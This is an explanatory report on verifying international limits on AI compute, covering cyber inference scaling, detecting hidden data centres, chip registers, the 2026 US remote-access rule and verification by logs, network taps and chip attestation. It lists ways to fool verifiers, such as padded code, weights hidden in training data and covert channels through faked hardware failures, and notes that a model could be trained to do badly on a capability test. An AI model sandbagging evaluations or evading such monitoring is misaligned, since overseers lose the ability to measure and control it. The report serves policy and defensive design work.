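Even if the count is accurate, a ceiling on compute restrains a capability only if results depend on the amount of compute used. The evidence that they do is fairly strong for cyber work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt. Each doubling of the number of tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

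*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models tested on 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of difficult medical questions, all six models tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. A ceiling would therefore affect searches for software flaws far more than medical advice.

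Even in cyber work, a ceiling on tokens has a limited effect on any single attempt, because the success rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points for each doubling, so halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens would lower the success rate only from 30 to about 25 percent.

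The total also doesn't show how an actor divides the tokens between attempts. With 100 million tokens, the model in this example could make 50 short attempts and expect 2.5 successes, or make two long attempts and expect 0.6. The short attempts produce more successes in total, but some hard tasks require a long one. A state looking for many ordinary flaws could therefore report the same number of tokens as a state looking for a single, very difficult flaw.

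Token use can be roughly related to human work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. It found that the tokens needed rise with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. A task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and no model completed the network attack that takes a person 20 hours with fewer than 30 million. Negotiators might therefore be able to express a ceiling in hours of skilled work, but individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it in only these two fields.

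Beyond some point, more tokens may also stop helping. AISI found in April that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on the network attack at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a newer version of the model and found that it levelled off before that limit, with average completion high but short of the full attack. They tested five models on this one simulation, and three were still improving at the limit.

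### Better algorithms

A fixed number of operations achieves more as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on tasks the models could solve and found that newer ones used significantly fewer tokens in four of six sets of tasks. The savings were largest for cyber tasks and HealthBench, smaller for software engineering, and not significant for advanced mathematics or a test of expert knowledge. Progress is also uneven within fields. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set.

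Newer models solved tasks that older ones did not solve at all, and this improvement was more consistent than the reduction in tokens. An exchange rate between old and new compute cannot express this improvement, because no tested amount of the older model's work produced the same result.

The tenfold yearly fall in prices that Withers reported suggests a faster change, but part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. The rate matters for a treaty. If a ceiling stays the same for five years while the compute needed for a given result halves every two years, the ceiling will allow almost six times as many results at the end as at the beginning. It will allow 32 times as many if the compute needed halves every year, and about 1,000 times as many if it halves every six months.

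Baker and colleagues conclude that limits on compute probably can't keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while people prepare defences, before the same abilities become cheap. Governments could lengthen that period by also limiting AI hardware manufacturing or expensive experiments on new algorithms, but Baker and colleagues call this costly. Regularly revising the ceiling would be less drastic, but the parties would have to agree each time on how much algorithms had improved, and a state with growing computing needs would have a reason to report little progress.

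### Capable models on a few chips

Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

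These models are cheap to run. The blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's prices of about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models completed the attack. The figures are based on advertised prices, which sellers can set above or below cost, so a seventyfold difference in price doesn't imply a seventyfold difference in compute.

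The number of chips can be very small. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations to process 100 million tokens. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, that takes about 14 hours on one chip, or less than two hours on eight. Eight chips running for 90 days could make about 1,200 such attempts. A small operator would probably run them much less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed they could make more than 100. Eight chips are 0.008 percent of the company's 100,000, far too few to detect in any realistic balance.

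Baker and colleagues accept that small-scale use could go undetected because it falls within the measurement error of physical sensors. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting it from compute rules to protect privacy and avoid burdening ordinary users, although they warn that narrow models that use little compute can also be dangerous. If security features in chips kept a closed model's weights encrypted and let only approved chips decrypt them, a verifier might be able to account for every copy, even one run on a few machines. This would not help with a model that anyone can already download.

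A count of compute therefore cannot show that a country has no AI capability for cyberattacks, but it could show a difference in scale. The company's 100,000 chips could make about 15 million attempts in the time that eight chips make 1,200. Attacking thousands of networks at once, or searching through most of the world's widely used software, requires capacity that is much harder to hide.

### Compute weighted by ability

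One response to unequal models is to give more weight to compute that a more capable model uses. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on its cyber tests, proposes measuring the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Using tokens instead of money gives a possible weight. Suppose that, on an agreed set of cyber tasks, an older model needs 40 million tokens for each success and a newer model of the same size needs 10 million. An operation by the newer model would then count four times as much:

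$$\text{weighted use} = \sum_m w_m \times C_m$$

Here $C_m$ is the compute that model $m$ used and $w_m$ is its weight. The 47 trillion tokens in the remainder would correspond to about 1.2 million successes with the older model or 4.7 million with the newer one.

This total would be a closer measure of capability consumption than raw operations, but it depends heavily on the test. A model could get a high weight for finding software flaws and a low one for medicine. The weight also depends on how many tokens the testers allow. AISI estimates that the best models, when limited to 2.5 million tokens, can reliably complete cyber tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million, they can complete tasks that take about 14 hours. AISI keeps the lower limit in its regular measurements partly because its tasks would be too easy at the higher one to show the limits of the models'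 abilities. If the older model solves none of the agreed tasks, its cost per success is infinite and the ratio is meaningless.

The governments in the agreement would first have to choose the tasks, the token limits and the software that lets a model use tools. Each would want low weights for its own models and high weights for its rival's. Developers would then have to hand over their models, including unreleased ones, for testing. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test. Somebody would have to repeat the work for each important new version. A technical body that both sides trusted could do this, but its results would show each side how good the other's best models were at cyberattacks, and neither would be likely to want that revealed.

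British and American government institutes have already tested Moonshot's model together, but their countries are allies, and they could examine the model without China's help because its weights were public. Rivals would have to agree on tests for models that they keep secret, including military ones. A few broad classes of model might be easier to negotiate than an exact weighting for each model, although every boundary between classes would give developers a reason to stay just below it.

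Weights also make the unexplained remainder matter more, because nobody knows which model did the hidden work. A cautious verifier would have to assume it was the most capable model the inspected party could have used. If the declared 97 percent came from models with a weight of one, and the other 3 percent could have come from a model with a weight of four, the remainder would grow from 3 percent of the raw total to 11 percent of the weighted total.

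## How could undeclared computing capacity be found?

Compute accounting covers only the chips a verifier knows about. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and accounts for everything they did, but also runs 10,000 chips it never declared. The extra chips appear on neither side of the balance, so the unexplained remainder is zero even though the country has done 10 percent more work than it reported. Iraq's secret nuclear sites escaped the IAEA's accounts in the same way.

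Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at finding undeclared computing capacity. Inspectors can monitor the chips in a known building of any size and, as a last resort, cut its power. But smaller buildings are harder to find if inspectors don't already know about them, and better algorithms may make dangerous work possible in smaller buildings.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods, grouped by whose consent each one needs. Five need no consent from the suspected country: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's permission. Location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use need an agreement on how companies design chips. The methods are meant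 to find large training runs and unauthorised data centres, and Wasil and colleagues left the unauthorised use of finished models to later work.

### Buildings, heat and electricity

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so the best clue in a satellite image is its cooling equipment. Infrared images can show the heat itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a building full of chips may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. Neither kind of image shows whether the chips run AI models or a bank's database, and in 2024 AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity that data centres used.

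Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a verifier could see at different sizes. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
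| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

The largest of these facilities would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building that small would be unusual. The smallest facility fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive exterior features.

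The 10 MW limit comes from a single study by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to fix the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. The detection rate also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake. In a country with a million commercial buildings, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would leave inspectors with 1,000 ordinary buildings to check. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside, and a government can refuse to let the aircraft fly over.

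Electricity records could also help reveal undeclared data centres, whose load stays high at night when most businesses use less power. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but many other sites have the same pattern. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and thought this was probably an undercount. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Sites that generate their own electricity may not appear in a utility's records.

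Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Power monitoring gets the top rating for coarse detection, but it still needs engineering work before it can distinguish AI from other heavy computing. Ansari found no published figure for its false-alarm rate. The paper's example of a distinctive power profile is the training of the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages only 150 kilowatts, similar to the supermarkets and cold stores near the bottom of the table.

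Power use also becomes a weaker clue as chips become more efficient. According to the MIRI report, performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that takes 10 MW today would take about 1 MW in five years, too little for Clymer's classifier to recognise.

A state could also spread a large amount of computing capacity across many small sites. The MIRI report puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW, which would make a single site hard to overlook. But a site with 5,000 of them draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and developers are getting better at training one model across distant sites. Even if twenty such sites cost 30 percent more than a single large one, a determined state could afford the difference.

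Running finished models is even easier to spread across many sites, because separate jobs don't need to exchange data. A thousand searches for software flaws can run in a thousand places with little loss. Looking for large buildings is therefore a better check on training than on capability consumption. According to the MIRI report, searching for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Otherwise, the report recommends tracking the chips.

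The same report rates satellite images as highly feasible and available within a year, although it doubts that they can distinguish AI data centres from others. Its ratings, like Ansari's, describe how soon somebody could use a method, not how likely the method is to find a hidden site.

### Production and sales records

Every advanced chip is made in one of very few factories, fewer than 20 according to the MIRI report. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier can use one company's records to check another's. For example, if a chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered 6 million stacks for it, the chip maker can't have produced more than 1 million of those chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also estimate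 a factory's maximum output from its floor area and the number of its printing machines.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If that remains true, and the parties track every new chip from the time it leaves the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The assumption may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry and experts disagree about how far behind it is.

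The existing stock of chips is harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it assigned about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of these. Their rough judgement gives a loose upper limit on the largest cluster that anyone could be hiding. A million chips is about 5 percent of the world's stock, more than the 3 percent remainder in the accounting example.

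Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large buildings. Delaying an agreement also makes the search harder, because the number of chips is growing. In late 2024, the MIRI report put the number of high-performance AI chips in the low millions. Its count and Epoch AI's may include different chips, but there are clearly more to find now.

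Customs records can reveal chips that pass through a third country. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and Ansari rates this kind of analysis as usable now. However, the customs code for integrated circuits also covers chips for cars and washing machines, and customs records miss chips that a country makes for itself. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspicious transfers, but this would catch a secret buyer only if its purchases looked different from those of ordinary cloud companies.

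### Registers and spot checks

In a chip register, owners report each chip and its location to a regulator, and update the entry whenever they sell or move it. The MIRI report considers this highly feasible within a year, and Ansari puts it in the second of four tiers, where the work is engineering and not basic research. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check a random sample. If a share $f$ of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check $n$ of them, the chance that they notice is

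$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1 percent of the chips on a register are missing, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. This is true whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million, so large diversions take few checks to detect. But if only 100 chips are missing from a register of 1 million, 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of finding a gap, and inspectors would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95 percent. Chips also break and go to repair, so a single gap is only weak evidence of diversion.

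Sampling from the register can't reveal a chip that nobody registered, so the register has to start from factory records rather than owners' reports. Printed serial numbers are also easy to copy. The MIRI report estimates that giving each chip an identity that a hostile state could not forge would take one to three years.

### Location by signal delay

A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

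$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{\text{signal speed} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

A server can limit where a chip could be by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. It is probably within 1,000 km, because signals in optical cables travel at about two-thirds of that speed. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Servers in several cities give overlapping circles, and the chip has to be somewhere in the overlap.

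This is enough to show that a chip is in Europe rather than East Asia. It works less well near a border, since a delay of even one millisecond only narrows the chip's location to a circle with a radius of 150 km, and it can't distinguish between neighbouring buildings. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but the MIRI report describes it as easy to fake.

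The method fails if somebody extracts the key, because another device could then answer from an approved location. According to the MIRI report, today's chips probably wouldn't withstand a state with physical access to them, and location checks would take two to four years to arrive. Ansari is more optimistic about the software, and argues that even a state could hardly take apart thousands of chips one by one. On this view, the greater danger is a weakness planted during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip of that type. Older chips may lack the necessary features, and chips without an internet connection can't answer. Many military computers are offline, so inspectors would have to visit them or leave them out.

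### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, but a cluster's heaviest traffic runs between its own chips and never leaves the building. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment can help detect underground sites. They have to be close by, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a whole country. The MIRI report also proposes tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts who could build advanced models or chips. This would help more with detecting secret development than secret use, because running a finished model takes far less expertise.

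People inside a project know things that satellites can't see, including the purpose of the work. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent for rewarding people who report such information. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the three received $83 million.

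The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends on how many people know about it. The formula for spot checks applies here, with $f$ as the chance that one person reports it and $n$ as the number of insiders. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting, a project with 200 insiders has an 87 percent chance of exposure, and one with 20 has an 18 percent chance. The calculation overstates the chance of exposure because it treats each decision as independent, while fear of punishment affects everybody at once.

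That fear also makes the American precedent weak. The government protects a bank employee who reports fraud, but somebody who reveals a government's own secret programme may face prison. Wasil and colleagues propose protection across borders and regular interviews between inspectors and staff, so that employees don't have to approach inspectors themselves. An agreement could require such interviews at declared sites, but inspectors would have nobody to interview at an undeclared site. Its exposure would depend on a defector or a leak, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

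### Hidden capacity that could remain

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that today's methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000, although sites near the upper end would be hard to hide. By the earlier estimate for a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10,000 chips could run about 1.5 million attempts at AISI's simulated network attack in 90 days.

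Small or scattered holdings are harder to detect, and so are AI chips in large data centres that mostly do other work. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out ordinary graphics cards, which people own in far greater numbers. One draft treaty in their comparison would require monitoring of every cluster of 16 or more H100 chips. That limit could not be enforced with images or power meters, so it would depend almost entirely on the register.

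### Whose use is it?

Even a complete map of the world's chips would not show who uses them. An organisation can own chips, rent them in another country, or buy a model's output from a foreign company. A country's consumption therefore works like its consumption of any traded good:

$$\text{use} = \text{work on chips at home} - \text{work sold abroad} + \text{work bought abroad}$$

If a country has 100,000 chips, rents out 20,000 of them to foreigners and rents 30,000 from abroad, its organisations are using 110,000. Inspectors who counted the chips on its territory would find only 100,000. They would need customer records to correct the figure, and other countries hold many of those.

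The billing records that cloud companies could use for a compute balance also show which account used the chips, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. Ansari gives the second-highest rating to identity checks, which would establish who owns and controls a customer. A customer can still hide the size of its work by dividing it among companies that don't share information. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that BLOOM's training, about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, could in theory have looked like 58 separate jobs of $10^{22}$, with each company seeing only a modest customer. Another proposal in Ansari's survey is for providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total nears a limit, without reading the customer's code or data.

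Purchases of model output are harder to attribute because the same chips serve thousands of customers at once, so no chip can be assigned to any one of them. The seller knows how many tokens each account bought and from which model, but the account may belong to a reseller or a contractor. An agreement would also need a rule for whose use it is when a company in Singapore, with a parent company in China, rents American-owned chips in Malaysia.

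### The American rule on remote access

The United States answered that question in November 2026 by looking at the customer's parent company. Its export controls had long kept advanced chips from Chinese companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI.)

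Under the rule's main test, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

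Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score, so the measure avoids one of the difficulties in counting operations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 chips. Those chips would draw less than 1 MW, well below what Clymer's classifier could recognise, so enforcement has to rely on records.

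The rule creates some of those records. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers have owners in the restricted countries, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The law firm adds that the rule also applies when somebody uses remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies, so it covers some purchases of model output. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

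The rule is clearly limited as a way to measure consumption because its threshold is a speed. It restricts how much a customer could do but doesn't record how much the customer did. On the same assumptions as before, a customer with just under 750 chips could still make about 110,000 attempts at the simulated network attack in 90 days. American officials may also learn a good deal about the chips that Chinese companies rent, but the rule gives China no comparable information about American use.

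## How could use in a known data centre be checked?

Once a verifier knows where an operator's chips are, it still has to find out what the chips were used for. The operator could hand over its records, but these contain its models, its customers' questions and, if the operator is an army, its plans. A rival would therefore have to confirm that the records are true without reading them.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how chips are used for training. As Baker and colleagues recount, the chips would securely log values during a training run, and a verifier would later repeat parts of the run on a trusted cluster to see whether it got the same results. Newer designs also use logging and repetition, but they cover inference too, which matters more than training for capability consumption.

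### One reporting period

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which has 100,000 chips, must account for 90 days of use. Most of the following steps come from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026. Nobody has built the system yet.

1. The operator logs each job, including the model, the input, the output and the settings needed to repeat it.
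2. Somebody calculates a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of every record and sends it to the verifier. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network cables do this. The operator keeps the records themselves.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the records behind them.
4. The operator feeds these records into sealed machines inside its own building. The machines check that each record matches its hash, run the same model on the same input, and compare the result with the logged output.
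5. Meters outside the chips provide an estimate of all the work the chips did, and the verifier checks whether the declared jobs account for it.
6. If anything fails to match, the verifier sends the operator a query.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find a second file with the same string. By sending the hash, the operator commits itself to a record without showing it. It can't rewrite the record after learning that the verifier has picked it. (A very short record, such as "yes" or "no", would be easy to guess and test, so the operator can add a secret random number before hashing it.)

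The operator must commit to the log before the verifier chooses its samples. Otherwise, the operator could prepare honest records for the sampled jobs and invent the rest.

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the operator has failed the check outright. If the sealed machines can't reproduce the logged output, the operator may have lied about the job, or there may be a technical fault. If the machines disagree with each other, no result leaves the room and both sides investigate.

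A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory and produce the same mismatch as cheating. Excusing every mismatch as a malfunction makes cheating safer, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every software bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to learn the usual causes of false alarms in advance, and to agree on a sequence of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of error or malice. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving on to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or temporarily halting the cluster.

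### How many records to check

The formula for spot checks on a chip register, $1 - (1 - f)^n$, also applies to records, where $f$ is the share of records that are false and $n$ is the number the verifier checks.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the example of 3,200 checks when one record in a thousand is false:

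$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3200} \approx 0.96$$

As with the register, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the log. But a thousandth of a large data centre's work is still a lot. For the company with 100,000 chips, it would be enough for about 15,000 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a false share of one in a million, enough for about 15 attempts at the attack, the verifier would need about 3 million checks.

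The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but in practice they may not be. In the simplest version of Cankaya's design, the hashes don't line up with individual jobs, so the verifier has to ask for whole stretches of the log. Suppose it checks 3,000 records in 30 stretches of 100, and the operator has put all its false records together in one part of the log. The verifier then has roughly 30 independent samples instead of 3,000, and its chance of catching a false share of one in a thousand falls from 95 percent to about 3 percent. Cankaya suggests that the operator could label where each job begins and ends, with the sealed machines checking the labels, so that the verifier can pick jobs one at a time.

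The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, 3,200 checks give an 80 percent chance of detection instead of 96 percent. Jobs also differ in size, so a verifier who cares about compute should pick jobs with probability proportional to the operations they took. Otherwise an operator could hide a lot of work in a few very large records.

Cankaya argues that even an imperfect chance of detection can deter a state that wants to stay in an agreement. Such a state has to hide every attempt to cheat, and one failure exposes it. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, deterrence also depends on what the state would lose if the other parties caught it.

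### Repeating the work

The verifier checks inference by rerunning the declared model on a sample of the prompts. Training takes too long to repeat in full, so the operator saves a copy of the model at intervals, and the verifier repeats the training between two consecutive copies. AI chips can also run other programs, such as physics simulations. Baker and colleagues propose checking many of these in the same way, by saving the program's state at intervals, or having the operator move them to other kinds of chip.

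Repeating a computation honestly may still give a slightly different answer. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a tiny change can make a language model choose another word. According to Cankaya, the verifier can reproduce the original answer exactly if the operator records the type of chip, the precise weights, the software versions, the way the chips divided the work and the number of requests they processed together. Only the last of these changes while a model is serving customers, and recording it takes only one number.

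With this information, the verifier could also imitate the operator's chips in software on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one, so it would be practical only on a very small scale.

A successful repetition shows that the declared job gives the declared result, but not that the operator ran it during the reporting period. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this gap:

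- An operator could claim to have run one job many times when it had run it once and copied the answer.
- It could pad its code with calculations that have no effect, declare them, and skip them in practice.
- It could answer from a model whose outputs a smaller one can predict, run the smaller one, and declare the cost of the larger.
- In training, it could hide finished weights inside the "training data" and use code that simply copies them out.

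All of these tricks would free chip time for hidden work while the total still appeared correct. The verifier could look for duplicates, inspect the code for useless steps, and require the operator to log some of the model's internal values as well as its final answer. For training, it could require a random starting point and a random order for the data, which defeats any trick that depends on a carefully chosen sequence. Baker and colleagues consider padded code the hardest of the compute-inflating tricks to catch. They also say these defences have had only limited experimental testing and that someone may find new attacks.

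### Three sources of evidence

An operator that writes its own log can leave jobs out, and no amount of sampling will find a record that doesn't exist. The verifier needs evidence from the hardware that the log is complete. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources:

| Source | What it records | What the verifier must trust | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | Signed statements about the model, code and data | The chip's design, manufacture, system software and secret key | The approved software leaks nothing |
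| Network taps | Samples or hashes of the data on the cables | The taps, and the barriers that stop data going round them | The taps send out only what both sides agreed |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | The sensors, and the estimate of work based on them | The sensors contain no hidden spying equipment |

### Attestation by the chip

A chip with secure boot starts only if its system software is on an approved list. If the chip also holds a secret key that its owner can't read, the approved software can sign statements about what the chip does. These attestations could confirm, for example, that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt.

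An operator might delete the attestation for a forbidden job. To guard against this, the chip could keep a running count of its attestations in storage that the operator can't alter, and the verifier could compare that count with the number received. Alternatively, the chip could limit its own functions unless it regularly gets confirmation that the verifier has received its attestations.

Baker and colleagues think this route could eventually have the smallest margin of error, because it records the computation directly instead of inferring it from outside. Parts of it already exist. AISI has used similar chip features in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The participants in that pilot were cooperating, but a treaty verifier has to consider that a government and its chip and cloud companies may be working together to deceive it.

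The security record of such features is poor. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and secure start-up. Software updates can fix some of these flaws, but usually not those in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has about five times as many leading chips.

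A verifier could take some chips apart, layer by layer, and compare them with the published design, but this could miss some sabotage. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip without adding or moving any circuits. They changed only the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. He therefore recommends that researchers give a much lower priority to building AI chips that two rival states can both trust.

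### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. It is a separate device, so its makers can keep it simple and the verifier does not have to rely on the AI chip. Engineers can also add taps to existing data centres.

A tap reveals more the closer it is to the chips. Connections between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory, carry terabytes every second, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Connections between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second, which is easier to handle but would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. A tap there could keep only random samples or hashes. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such data that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

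Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are a related proposal. The early version, from 2024, would put AI chips in tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work. A 2025 version includes taps that check the work against the operator's claims. Both sides would have to trust the added device and its casing. Whoever controls the blocking mechanism could also shut down a rival's data centre, so the designers propose requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

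Cankaya prefers to tap the cables that link groups of a few hundred chips to the rest of the network. These cables carry prompts and answers, which show more about a job than the internal numbers that chips exchange. For inference, the heavy communication can stay within each group, so the tap has much less to record. His target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has priced a finished system.

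If the verifier builds the tap, the operator will worry that it leaks secrets, and if the operator builds it, the verifier will worry that it ignores some of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. It uses passive splitters, each essentially two glass fibres fused together, which send identical copies of a light signal to two places. Both sides can inspect the glass under a microscope. The verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends the hashes out. A splitter on that outgoing cable gives the operator a copy, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

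The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Every packet of network data has a header, and some of the numbers in it can take almost any value, so an operator could use them as a code. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers. Neither side may choose these alone, so each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

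The gateway checks what leaves a building and does not directly show what the chips inside are doing. A hidden job could still run, but its owner would need another way to get the result out. Guards and sensors therefore have to rule out radio signals, signals on the power lines and smuggled drives. Even then, a few channels would remain. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 hardware failures a day. An operator could fake these failures and use the exact point at which each one cuts off an answer to send up to 13 bits, or about 1,250 bits a day in total.

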